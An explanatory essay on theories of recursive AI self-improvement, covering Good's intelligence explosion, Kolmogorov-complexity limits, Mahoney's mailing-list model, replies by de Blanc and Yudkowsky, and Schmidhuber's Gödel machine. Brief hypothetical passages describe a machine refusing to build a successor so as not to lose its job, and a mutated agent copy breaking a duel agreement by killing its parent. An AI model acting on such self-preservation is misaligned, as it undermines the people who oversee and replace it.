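# Self-improvement in isolation and in an environment: what thought experiments about idealised agents can show

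## What it means to reason about self-improvement without a world

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. Much of the theory concerns a program with nothing around it. In the simplest case, the program is sealed in a box with unlimited time and no input, and the question is whether it gets smarter. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, that deliberates undisturbed for millennia without observing the outside world, and to guess how much wisdom it would have by now. But the AI systems that people hope for or fear run experiments, read the internet and depend on chips that other people make. Whether an answer about the sealed program also holds for these systems is a separate and harder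 question.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever the observations come from and the actions affect. A chess program's environment is the board and its opponent, and a trading program's is the market. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. Its utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and theorists usually assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

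Self-modification is an agent's change to its own program, policy or goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) adds this to the standard model of an agent by splitting each action into two parts. One part acts on the environment, and the other selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy never modifies itself, and an agent with only one policy to choose from is the same as the standard agent. In a related model, the agent selects its next utility function instead of its next policy.

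A program can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement by how deep the change goes. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing the underlying algorithm, which is only self-modification. A genetic algorithm that tunes its parameters against a fixed measure of success improves itself, but the returns soon diminish. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to become better at improving itself. Yampolskiy shows how easily this fails with the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns the requirement into a test.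 A system passes if the successor it helps build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and if such gains continue in later successors. Yampolskiy's program fails this test because its gains shrink from the second pass.

Self-improvement has no meaning until someone fixes a standard of "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, therefore defines it relative to an evaluator, which is any mechanism that turns a candidate into a quality signal, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a human rater. Schaul notes that without feedback, only self-modification remains.

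### Good's argument

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with codifying the term for this idea in writings of 2001 and 2007, but the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good already expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he gave the version that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

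The first steps of Good's argument are a definition and an observation, and both are hard to dispute. The last step needs a further assumption, because a machine that designs better successors may make them only slightly better, and each improvement may take more effort than the previous one saved. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis holds, an induction over generations leads from a slightly better machine to a superintelligent one. Good's premises alone are just as consistent with gains that shrink from 20% to 3% to nothing.

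These steps do not mention a world, which may be why it was so easy to separate the argument from its setting and study it in the abstract. But Good and Alan Turing both described machines that interact with a world outside them. Good expected his machine to learn from experience through its input and output, by positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor who would teach it much as one teaches a child. Turing had made a similar proposal in 1950, as Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI*, which was to write a program that imitates the mind of a child and then educate it. Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", which somebody would have to make.

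### Four kinds of isolation

Calling a system "isolated" or "closed" does not specify whether it lacks information, an external check, a place in the modelled world, or outside labour and equipment. Yampolskiy, for example, asked in a single question whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system or would need the internet, people and other AI agents.

Take information. A program that receives nothing after it starts has only its own code and whatever data came with it. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual way to measure how much that is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

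K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a program be much shorter than the record itself. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The value of K(x) changes by at most a constant with the choice of U, and no general method computes it. K(x) does not measure intelligence, since the coin flips score highest and are useless. But it does limit what an isolated deterministic program can produce, because the program's initial code determines everything it will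 ever output.

A program may start far below that ceiling. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A row of cells contains a single 1 and otherwise 0s, and a learner may inspect only some of the cells. With eight cells, the position of the 1 is three bits of information. A learner that inspects no cells gains none of these bits, one that inspects four gains two on average, and one that inspects seven gains all three, though the row itself never changes. Similarly, a sealed program can get closer to its ceiling by computing more, without violating any law of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further and proposes a new measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, on the ground that Kolmogorov complexity and its statistical relative,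 Shannon information, assume an observer with unlimited power.

An external check is a test of success that does not merely repeat the system's own judgement. Lacking such a check is different from operating without people, though the two are easy to confuse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates its own tasks, obtains feedback, and selects and commits changes without outside intervention. A system with a high degree of loop closure could still test its hypotheses against instrument readings and find them wrong. Zenil and colleagues see the problem in a loop whose training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness.

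The check can even be part of the closed system. Schaul imagines a system that receives no outside information and contains an agent, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The agent earns one point for each new proof that passes, and it stores lemmas that it can reuse. It cannot get a bad proof past the verifier. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, because few other subjects have such a verifier. If a system can also rewrite its own standard of success, its scores become hard to interpret. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), better capability and a better definition of success "give the same number" when seen from inside the loop.

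Some models give the agent many observations and a clear score but leave its own machinery out of the modelled world. A dualistic agent interacts with its environment only through inputs and outputs, whereas an embedded agent is part of its environment, which is larger than the agent and can change it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, is dualistic. The model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* is dualistic to a lesser degree, because the agent's policy changes only when the agent names a new one, never because of a power failure, software bug or engineer.

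That leaves labour, equipment and computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole system of AI research and development, which may include human researchers, rather than an isolated agent. Where one draws this boundary affects what counts as self-improvement. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes human progress as self-improvement that is not recursive, since people passed on knowledge and infrastructure while their brains stayed the same. *From Grind to Grasp* gives more weight to what people passed on. Writing, printing and digital networks preserve earlier work, more contributors can work in parallel, and progress can speed up even while each further improvement takes more effort. Very little has improved in fifty thousand years if the boundary is drawn around one brain, but much more has if it is drawn around the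 society. *MetaRSI / RSI2* sensibly suggests giving two numbers for any result in self-improvement, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported.

A system can lack outside information and still have an independent check on its results, or the reverse. A Go program that trains against itself receives no games from outside, but the rules still determine who won. A language model that reads new web pages every day and grades its own summaries of them has a constant supply of information but no independent check on its grades. So an argument about one kind of isolation need not hold for another. A proof that a sealed program gains no information does not rule out the Go program improving from beginner to master, and more new pages may help the language model very little.

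### Limits, possibilities and four questions

Theorists use such models in two ways. Some want to prove a limit on self-improvement. Hall describes a widespread view in AI research, the "bootstrap fallacy", that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound is a mistake. The view rests on decades of learning programs that stopped improving at some disappointing level. Hall grants that this is true of many particular programs but asks what justifies extending the conclusion to all possible programs. A theorem about an idealised program would justify it if the theorem applied to them.

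Others try to prove that something can happen, or that something feared will not. One scheme that Yampolskiy describes considers every possible source code up to some length and adopts one that provably improves on the present program. It is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but no real computer could carry it out. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a certain ideal agent, though free to rewrite its own utility function, will never do so. The agent judges every rewrite by its current utility function and makes a change only for a strict gain. It already acts as well as possible by that function, so no rewrite offers a gain, though this is not guaranteed for an agent that miscalculates.

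A program in a sealed box with unlimited time has more time than any real system but lacks the outside input that most real systems receive. A proof that such a program cannot improve beyond some limit also applies when it has less time, but does not cover a program with an internet connection. If a proof shows instead that the boxed program can get smarter, the program evidently did not need input, but its improvement may depend entirely on the unlimited time.

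Physicists reason about frictionless planes, and philosophers of science dispute when such idealisation is informative. For models of self-improvement, four questions make that dispute concrete: what the model leaves out, what exactly follows from it, whether the conclusion still holds once the omitted part is restored, and what people have observed in real systems. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement and humans audit the outcome, so there is far more to observe about partly open systems than about sealed ones.

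Yampolskiy sets out an attempted proof that no program can give itself an ability it lacked. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into a version that can. The rewriting was then part of the original program's way of solving the problem, so the original could solve it after all, which contradicts the supposition. The model leaves out everything that might reach the program from outside. It also leaves out time, because "can solve" covers whatever the program would eventually do by any route. The proof therefore shows only that an isolated program never exceeds what it would eventually have become. Even that conclusion fails if the program has access to a textbook or a telescope, since the new version then owes its ability partly to something the old one never contained. Schaul cites an observed case, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which started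 from scratch and reached mastery. By the proof's definition, AlphaZero could already play like a master before its first game, which is not what anyone means by being able to play well.

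## Mahoney's program that receives no outside information

Yampolskiy's attempted proof has a forerunner in *Is there a model for RSI?*, an email about recursive self-improvement (RSI) that Matt Mahoney (2008) sent to SL4, a mailing list for discussing the singularity. Mahoney wrote that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart. He described the premise of the singularity as the idea that humans will soon be able to raise their own intelligence or build machines more intelligent than themselves. He reasoned that if RSI is possible, somebody should be able to simulate it on a small scale, with agents below human intelligence that make themselves more intelligent, up to the limits of the simulated world.

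Mahoney required that the agents receive no outside information about how to improve, and that no outside test be used to select among them. This excluded genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and a fitness function written by the programmer determines which ones survive. He knew of no model that met both conditions, whether in humans, animals, machines or software. Without one, he asked, why should anyone believe humanity is on the threshold of recursive self-improvement?

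Mahoney estimated that 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits, so about 99% of what such a brain can learn must come from somewhere other than the genes. His conditions exclude this outside information, including what people get from libraries, laboratories and critics. The lack of a simulation in which isolated agents improve is evidence about isolated agents, but Mahoney extended the conclusion to humanity without justifying it.

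### A definition without a world

In September Mahoney told the list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program, along with a draft paper that tried to define the term rigorously. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives the definitions. A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score. P(t) is the number that program P outputs within t steps when given the time limit t as input, or 0 if it has not finished by then. P has the goal G if, beyond some point, more time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q outscores P at some time limit, with a further condition on longer time limits. An improving sequence is an infinite sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each improves on the one before.

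So that programs can also write programs, Mahoney adds a special input, −1, on which a program outputs the code of another. P₁ is recursively self-improving if

Pₙ(−1) = Pₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ 1

and the resulting sequence is an improving sequence.

A toy example can satisfy this definition. Suppose the goal is to name as large a number as possible, so that G(x) = x. Program Pₙ answers n × t, and on the input −1 it prints its own code with n + 1 in place of n. Each program beats its predecessor at every time limit that lets both finish, and the sequence never ends. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a less trivial example, a program that searches for large prime numbers, varies its own source code and tests whether the changes find larger primes in the same time. The definition does not require later programs in either example to be better at finding improvements, which is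 what "recursive" usually means.

A list member called Denis raised a different objection, that "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, gave the example of a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The program keeps a changing list of pending moves. Someone who watches only that list could think the program is rewriting itself, but the program never changes. The objection applies to Mahoney's sequence too. One fixed program could run P₁ to get P₂, run P₂ to get P₃, continue for as long as time allows, and then give the last program's answer. Mahoney conceded that, by his paper's definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program with a goal, whose output would improve if it had more time.

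He then proposed a different criterion, based on what the system knows at the start. In this version, recursive self-improvement uses no outside information beyond what was available when it began. The agents must already know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress towards it. Mahoney accepted that this rules out machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic development. He added that in all of these the agents and the larger system have different goals, as a teacher's goals differ from a student's.

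But the examples he thought might count, such as books on how to write books and the use of computers to design faster computers, do not fit either. The author of a book on writing has learned from readers and editors, and a chip designer has to measure chips. Applied strictly, the condition excludes nearly everything people do to improve their ability to improve.

Denis's own proposal was to solve a problem by finding the shortest program that fits what is known about it, converting that into a program that runs on the available resources, and running it. Self-improvement then means carrying out these steps with less time and memory. No general method finds the shortest program, so Denis suggested restricting the search to problems that occur in the real world, which he thought were far fewer than the mathematically possible ones. His method therefore became feasible only with outside information,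 which Mahoney had excluded.

### Twenty bits in a million generations

Mahoney also proved a limit on how much an improving sequence can gain. Yampolskiy reports it as a limit of order log n on the complexity of the nth program, and infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. Strictly, the limit applies to the increase in complexity over the first program, which can have any complexity.

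The proof rests on the fact that anyone who has P₁ and the number n can reconstruct Pₙ. Run P₁ on the input −1 to get P₂, run P₂ on −1 to get P₃, and stop after n − 1 rounds. A program that outputs Pₙ can therefore consist of the shortest description of P₁, the number n, and a short loop. The shortest program that outputs Pₙ cannot be longer than this one, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms

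The middle term is the length of n in binary, which is about log₂ n digits. The smaller terms cover the loop, which has the same length for every n, and a marker that shows where the digits of n end. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), a handbook chapter, applies the same reasoning to a string of n ones. A program of about log n bits can print this string because it contains little more than the number n.

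For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is 19.93, so the number takes 20 binary digits. After a million generations, the program's complexity therefore exceeds the first program's by at most about 20 bits, plus about a dozen for the marker and a small fixed amount for the loop. Three typed characters take up 24 bits. To gain the billion bits that Mahoney thought a human brain could learn, the sequence would need roughly 2 to the power of a billion generations. The 20 bits record only how many generations have passed, so they are not knowledge in any ordinary sense.

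In June Mahoney had listed a simpler claim among the arguments against self-improvement, that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc showed on the list that this is false, and Thomas McCabe (2008) quotes his argument in full in the same thread. De Blanc's machine outputs a copy of itself, except that the copy has a model number one higher. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than machine 1, because there are only finitely many programs up to any given length. So some descendant must be more complex than machine 1. If machine N is the first such descendant, then machine N − 1 is no more complex than machine 1, yet it outputs machine N.

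De Blanc's machine still obeys Mahoney's bound. Machine N is machine 1 with a different number in it, and the number takes about log₂ N bits. With a small correction, the claim from June is that a machine's output can exceed the machine's complexity by at most a constant. That alone would allow complexity to grow by a million times the constant over a million generations. Mahoney's bound is much tighter because every generation repeats the same step, so a description of the result only has to add the number of repetitions to a description of the first machine.

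The machine with the millionth model number is no better at anything than the first, so complexity can rise, at least slightly, without any gain in ability. The replies to Mahoney depend on whether ability can also rise while complexity stays the same.

### Whether ability needs complexity

McCabe thought de Blanc was correct but beside the point, because complexity "isn't what we really care about" in a machine. He noted that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. If the PCs are identical, the difference is even smaller, because adding "a billion of these" to the description of one takes only about 30 bits. Yet nobody would infer that a billion PCs are about as useful as one. McCabe added that the input to any real device is hugely complex, which makes the issue moot. The theorem he cites limits the complexity of an output to that of the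 program plus that of its input, and under Mahoney's conditions there is no input. A microphone that picks up a thousand unpredictable bits per second adds more information in one second than Mahoney's sequence can add in a million generations.

Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepts that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot increase its complexity. Suppose a program simulates an evolutionary contest among 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner after a fixed number of generations. The code for the contest already determines the winner, so the winner is no more complex than that code, however intricate it looks. But a part can be more complex than the whole. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, so does the history of the universe, while a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where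 the Earth is. Mahoney's log n is a small instance of this, since it is the number of bits needed to pick one program out of the sequence.

The limit on complexity implies a limit on intelligence only if the two are connected. Yudkowsky examines an attempt to connect them through the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program solves it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program of up to N bits must itself have nearly N bits.

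We can see why by using such a solver to build a new program. The new program uses the solver to find which programs of up to N bits stop, runs those programs until they finish, continues for one step longer than the slowest of them, and then stops. It therefore runs longer than every program of up to N bits that stops, so it must be longer than N bits. Apart from the solver, it contains only the number N and a few instructions, so nearly all of its length must come from the solver.

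Opponents of self-improvement then conclude that a system must take in complexity from outside to solve the halting problem for larger programs, and that a closed system cannot improve. Yudkowsky calls this a non-sequitur because the theorem shows that complexity is necessary for solving the problem, but the opponents treat it as sufficient. He points out that adding random bits to a system increases its complexity without teaching it any mathematics.

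The right bits would still help, because a program only slightly longer than N bits can solve the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits. It stores whichever of them runs longest before stopping, runs it, and counts the steps. Any other program still running after that many steps will never stop. But no general method identifies the program to store, and a system that received it from outside could not check that it was the right one. Yudkowsky compares this to a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers. An agent could learn from the light only if its makers had built it to trust the light and the light happened to be truthful. An agent with unlimited memory would not need to see a proof written in the sky, because it could already have listed every possible message, including that one, and checked them all.

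Yudkowsky's main example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves in it, builds computers, spreads between galaxies and does science for longer than any ordinary notation can express. By the mathematical definition, this civilisation and everything it has learned amount to 400 bits. A single human brain takes many more bits to specify and is therefore more complex, but nobody would expect the human to win a contest against the civilisation. Yudkowsky grants that the civilisation should still be unable to find BB(100), the largest number of steps that any machine with 100 internal states can run before it stops.

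The example refutes the claim that fixed complexity keeps a system stupid. It is a much weaker guide to what a sealed program would actually do, because the civilisation depends on an amount of computation that no physical computer could perform. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that a self-improving mind might be more limited "in mere practice" if it runs on a laptop, and that caveat applies to every system anyone will build. Somebody would also have to find the right 400 bits among 2⁴⁰⁰ candidates.

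The example also concerns mathematics, which suits a closed system best because the axioms already determine the answers. Facts about one's own surroundings can't be derived this way, and Yudkowsky notes that looking at the stars is good for working out where in the universe one is. A sealed program could simulate every possible city, but it could not tell which of them is outside its box. Picking one house out of a million takes 20 bits. Mahoney's sequence gains that many in a million generations, but the number of generations doesn't help the program find the house. Much of what people want from an intelligent machine depends on facts of this sort, such as how a particular protein folds or what a customer will pay, and an isolated system cannot work these out by thinking alone.

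A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone held the view it attacks. The commenter wrote that humans and AI systems receive sensory input, and that no one would argue that self-improvement has to happen without any. Mahoney's posts come close to being a counterexample. He included the absence of outside information in his definition, and he cited the lack of a sealed model as a reason for doubt about humanity's prospects. But he never claimed that a system with sensors cannot get better, and he called such improvement learning. Current usage is closer to the commenter's. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI models, finds that people define recursive self-improvement in very different ways. Some count any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models, while others count only feedback of a certain strength. Neither definition requires the models to improve without new data, so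 Mahoney's bound does not apply to what METR is trying to forecast.

### Parent and child play to the death

Five days after his first message, Mahoney proposed his own answer to the problem he had set, in a reply to another member, Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had suggested a model in which agents start out with artificial handicaps and remove them. Mahoney objected that the agents would have to recognise for themselves that a handicap was gone, and that they could never rise above the level they had before the handicap. He wanted the parent alone to decide which of its children are fit. To do that, the parent needs tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, proving a theorem, or winning at chess.

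Mahoney proposed that an agent make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, with both agreeing that the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. But Mahoney noted that, because the alteration is random, the copy may break the agreement, for example by killing its parent after losing its queen. He also noted that the agents may eventually solve chess completely, after which no further improvement is possible.

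A test that can grow, such as factoring longer and longer numbers, would avoid the second fault, but Mahoney's deeper objection was that no problems are provably hard. People believe that factoring is hard because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than those who failed. A general proof of hardness would not help much either, because a hard class of problems contains many easy cases, and choosing the hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them.

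Part of Mahoney's argument is too strong. Mathematicians have proved that chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, so the duel could continue on larger boards. Mahoney is right that nobody has such a proof for problems whose answers are easy to check, but the agents do not need one. An agent can multiply two large primes to make a problem whose answer it already knows. If its opponent cannot find the factors, the test has distinguished the two agents, even if nobody ever proves that factoring is hard.

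In Mahoney's last variant, the agents make up problems for each other, easy to check and perhaps hard to solve, and again play to the death. He believed that it would fail because a random change usually makes the child less intelligent than the parent, and the contest does not detect intelligence well enough to compensate. This is a real difficulty, but it affects how much computing the method needs more than whether it can work. If a slightly better child wins 51% of its games, a single game is almost no evidence that it is better. Over 10,000 games, chance alone typically moves the result by half a percentage point, so 51% begins to be distinguishable from 50%. Replacing the single deadly game with a long match would let the occasional good change survive, but it would take a great deal of computing.

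Whether Mahoney's bound applies to the duel depends on where the random changes come from. If a formula in the program generates them, the champion after n rounds can be computed from the original code and n, so it gains at most about log₂ n bits, however well it plays. If they come from a physical source such as radioactive decay, every change brings in outside information, and the bound no longer applies. Play could improve in either case. The rules of chess serve as the external check, as the rules of Go do for a program that trains against itself.

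Mahoney himself took some account of the environment in a message to another mailing list, on artificial general intelligence. He asked how simple a self-improving system could be, and guessed that it might have to be at least as complex as the machine or language it runs on plus a model of its environment, whose complexity he did not know.

### Other limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy places Mahoney's bound in a long list of obstacles, many of which would apply equally to a system that receives outside information. Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store. Some problems have a best possible solution, and once a program plays perfect checkers it cannot play better. Others are unsolvable at any level of intelligence, or probably require so much computation that only more hardware will help. These obstacles still leave room for a great deal of improvement,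 as Yampolskiy concedes for the physical limits, which present computers are very far from reaching. The essayist Gwern replies to the argument from computational difficulty that its theorems hold only under conditions that people tend to neglect. Problems often have more efficient solutions than their general class would suggest, and an AI can also use more resources than a human.

Other items on the list concern how a program can know that its new version is better. By Rice's theorem, no method can determine for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy notes that this is less of a problem for programs designed with a specific purpose. A self-improving system can also discard the candidates it cannot assess. He also asks how to rank two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker, and how a system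 could test for intelligence above its own level. Mahoney had asked the second question about humanity as a whole, since tests such as winning an election depend on the judgement of a large group. An external check reduces both difficulties. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that it could never have found, and in an environment where poker matters more than chess, the better poker program ranks higher.

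The No Free Lunch theorems, as Yampolskiy applies them, depend heavily on isolation. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, so a program with no information about which problems it will face has no reason to prefer one method over another. This is the same difficulty Denis has, and observing the actual world removes it, because some problems occur there more often than others.

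Yampolskiy also argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room for the result. But De Blanc's machine contains enough of its own description to build a copy, so self-description is not in itself an obstacle. A program cannot in general predict everything it will do without doing it, but it can run a successor on sample problems and compare the scores. Yampolskiy's analogy with perpetual motion is even weaker, because nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence, and every computer draws its energy from outside. His worry about errors is harder to dismiss. Bugs that do no immediate harm are difficult to detect, and they may accumulate from version to version, as mutations do, until they damage the system or its ability to judge its successors. Access to the world exposes errors that affect results, but it does not prevent bugs from accumulating.

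In his longer paper, Yampolskiy describes the fundamental open problem as whether a system can intentionally invent a more capable "and so a more complex" one. He thus assumes that a more capable system must be more complex, which Yudkowsky denied.

### Anton's version of the argument

The same connection is an explicit premise in a later argument by a Twitter user called Anton. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes most of it. Its steps are these:

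1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires a program to output one more complex than itself, which is a contradiction.

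De Blanc's machine shows that the last step is false as stated, though with an added constant it is close enough to true for Anton's purpose. The LessWrong reply focuses on the third step. A predictor is a rule for turning observations into predictions, and the ideal rule may be short. Ideal Bayesian reasoning, for example, needs only starting probabilities and a rule for updating them. A poor predictor makes its own particular mistakes, and describing them fully can take any number of bits. So the successor may well predict better than its predecessor without being more complex. A commenter on the post gives an example. One program stores a hundred measurements of a ball's path above the surface of the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program is shorter and more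 accurate.

Another commenter defended Anton by taking him to assume that the first program is already the shortest one with its level of accuracy. In that case, a better predictor could not be shorter, because it would also reach that level. The assumption supports part of the argument but is hard to believe of any actual system. As someone noted in a further reply, the first self-improving AI that humans write is unlikely to be the shortest possible program of its ability.

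In 2006, Shane Legg published a sound theorem close to Anton's third step, in a report that Mahoney also cites. It states that a program that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. Like the theorem about the halting problem, it concerns a guarantee that covers all cases. A system that has to predict one world, most of whose regularities may be simple, does not need such a guarantee.

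The LessWrong reply has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's example, because exact Bayesian reasoning over all computable hypotheses cannot be computed, and good approximations can take a great deal of computation. The post does note that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, and that speed is a natural target for self-improvement. A successor that makes the same predictions in a thousandth of the time would be more useful, but no better by Anton's measure.

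Anton also mentions "available information" in his first step, but he ignores it in the rest of his argument. The limit applies to what a program can write before either it or its successor has observed anything. A short learning program can write another short learning program. Once the second program begins to observe the world, the complexity of what it stores grows with its observations, and the length of the first program doesn't limit that growth.

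## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has a proof

Mahoney wanted a parent program to test its own children, but he found no test he trusted. Five years earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had proposed requiring a proof, which is a stricter standard than any test. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than continuing without it. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

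The Gödel machine continually receives inputs and acts on its surroundings, so Mahoney's bound of log n bits does not apply to it. But what it can do with those inputs depends on assumptions its designers wrote into it before it started.

### From the initial program to the switch

The machine has a single life of T time steps. Its memory at time t is a string of bits, s(t), and the variable Env(t) stands for the state of everything outside. One part of the memory holds inputs, another holds outputs, and a third holds the program, p. The machine's goal is a utility function, for which Schmidhuber's standard example is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

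u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward the machine receives as input at time t, and E is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probabilities.

The initial program has two halves that run side by side. One deals with the environment by some ordinary method, such as a standard learning algorithm, and need not be any good. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that the programmer supplies:

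- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward and utility axioms define success and give the cost of every instruction and action.
- Environment axioms restrict how the outside world can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, including the program itself.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.

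The program can contain its own description, as de Blanc's machine does.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each one can write a candidate successor, called switchprog, and build a proof about it line by line. The instructions add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no technique can add an invalid step. Another instruction brings observations into the proof by reading part of the memory and adding the contents as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at a certain time.

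Each proof technique gets computing time in proportion to a probability P that the programmer assigns in advance, with shorter techniques more probable. If the right technique would need f steps by itself, the whole search takes roughly f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in its order of complexity, because 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. But if each additional bit halves the probability, a technique of only 100 bits slows the search by a factor of about 10³⁰.

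The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a target theorem, which has the form

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether switchprog takes control (1) or the present program keeps running and searching (0). An instruction called check() tests whether the proof's last line has the required form and t₁ has not yet passed. If both are true, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ is over and starts switchprog. Nothing else can set the bit. Switchprog may overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

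### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This holds for any utility function that one can write down formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. The proof compares switching now with continuing to search, and the utility of continuing already includes any better successor that the search would find later. If a later successor were worth waiting for, switching now would not have higher utility, and the machine could not have proved that it did.

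Strictly, the last step needs more than consistency. Consistent axioms can still be false, and may then prove a false inequality, so the guarantee holds in the actual world only if the axioms are true of it.

The theorem also compares only switching now with continuing to search. A machine that never finds a target theorem will run its mediocre initial program for its whole life without violating the theorem. Schmidhuber accepts this. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power cannot adopt improvements whose value it cannot prove. A real machine also misses those whose proofs it cannot find in time.

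Schmidhuber replies that without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But people constantly adopt changes without proof and keep those that work. Some of his earlier programs did the same. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the proof of a rewrite has to cover all its consequences, including all later rewrites. Such proofs may be hard to obtain, since Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

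### Sorting lists and predicting rain

Suppose a Gödel machine sorts lists by comparing every pair of items, which takes 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000. A proposed rewrite would sort short pieces and merge them, using fewer than 10,000 comparisons. The hardware axioms determine what both routines do and how long they take, so the machine can prove that they always return the same list and that the second is faster. If making the change takes as much time as a million comparisons, the faster routine will have saved more than that by the third sort. The rest of the program stays the same, so the machine can keep searching for other rewrites and has more time to do it.

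The machine needs to prove only that it will sort at least three more such lists and that saving time increases its utility. If the proof searcher itself uses the routine, the machine may be able to prove the first point from its own code. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either option, because it only has to show which is higher.

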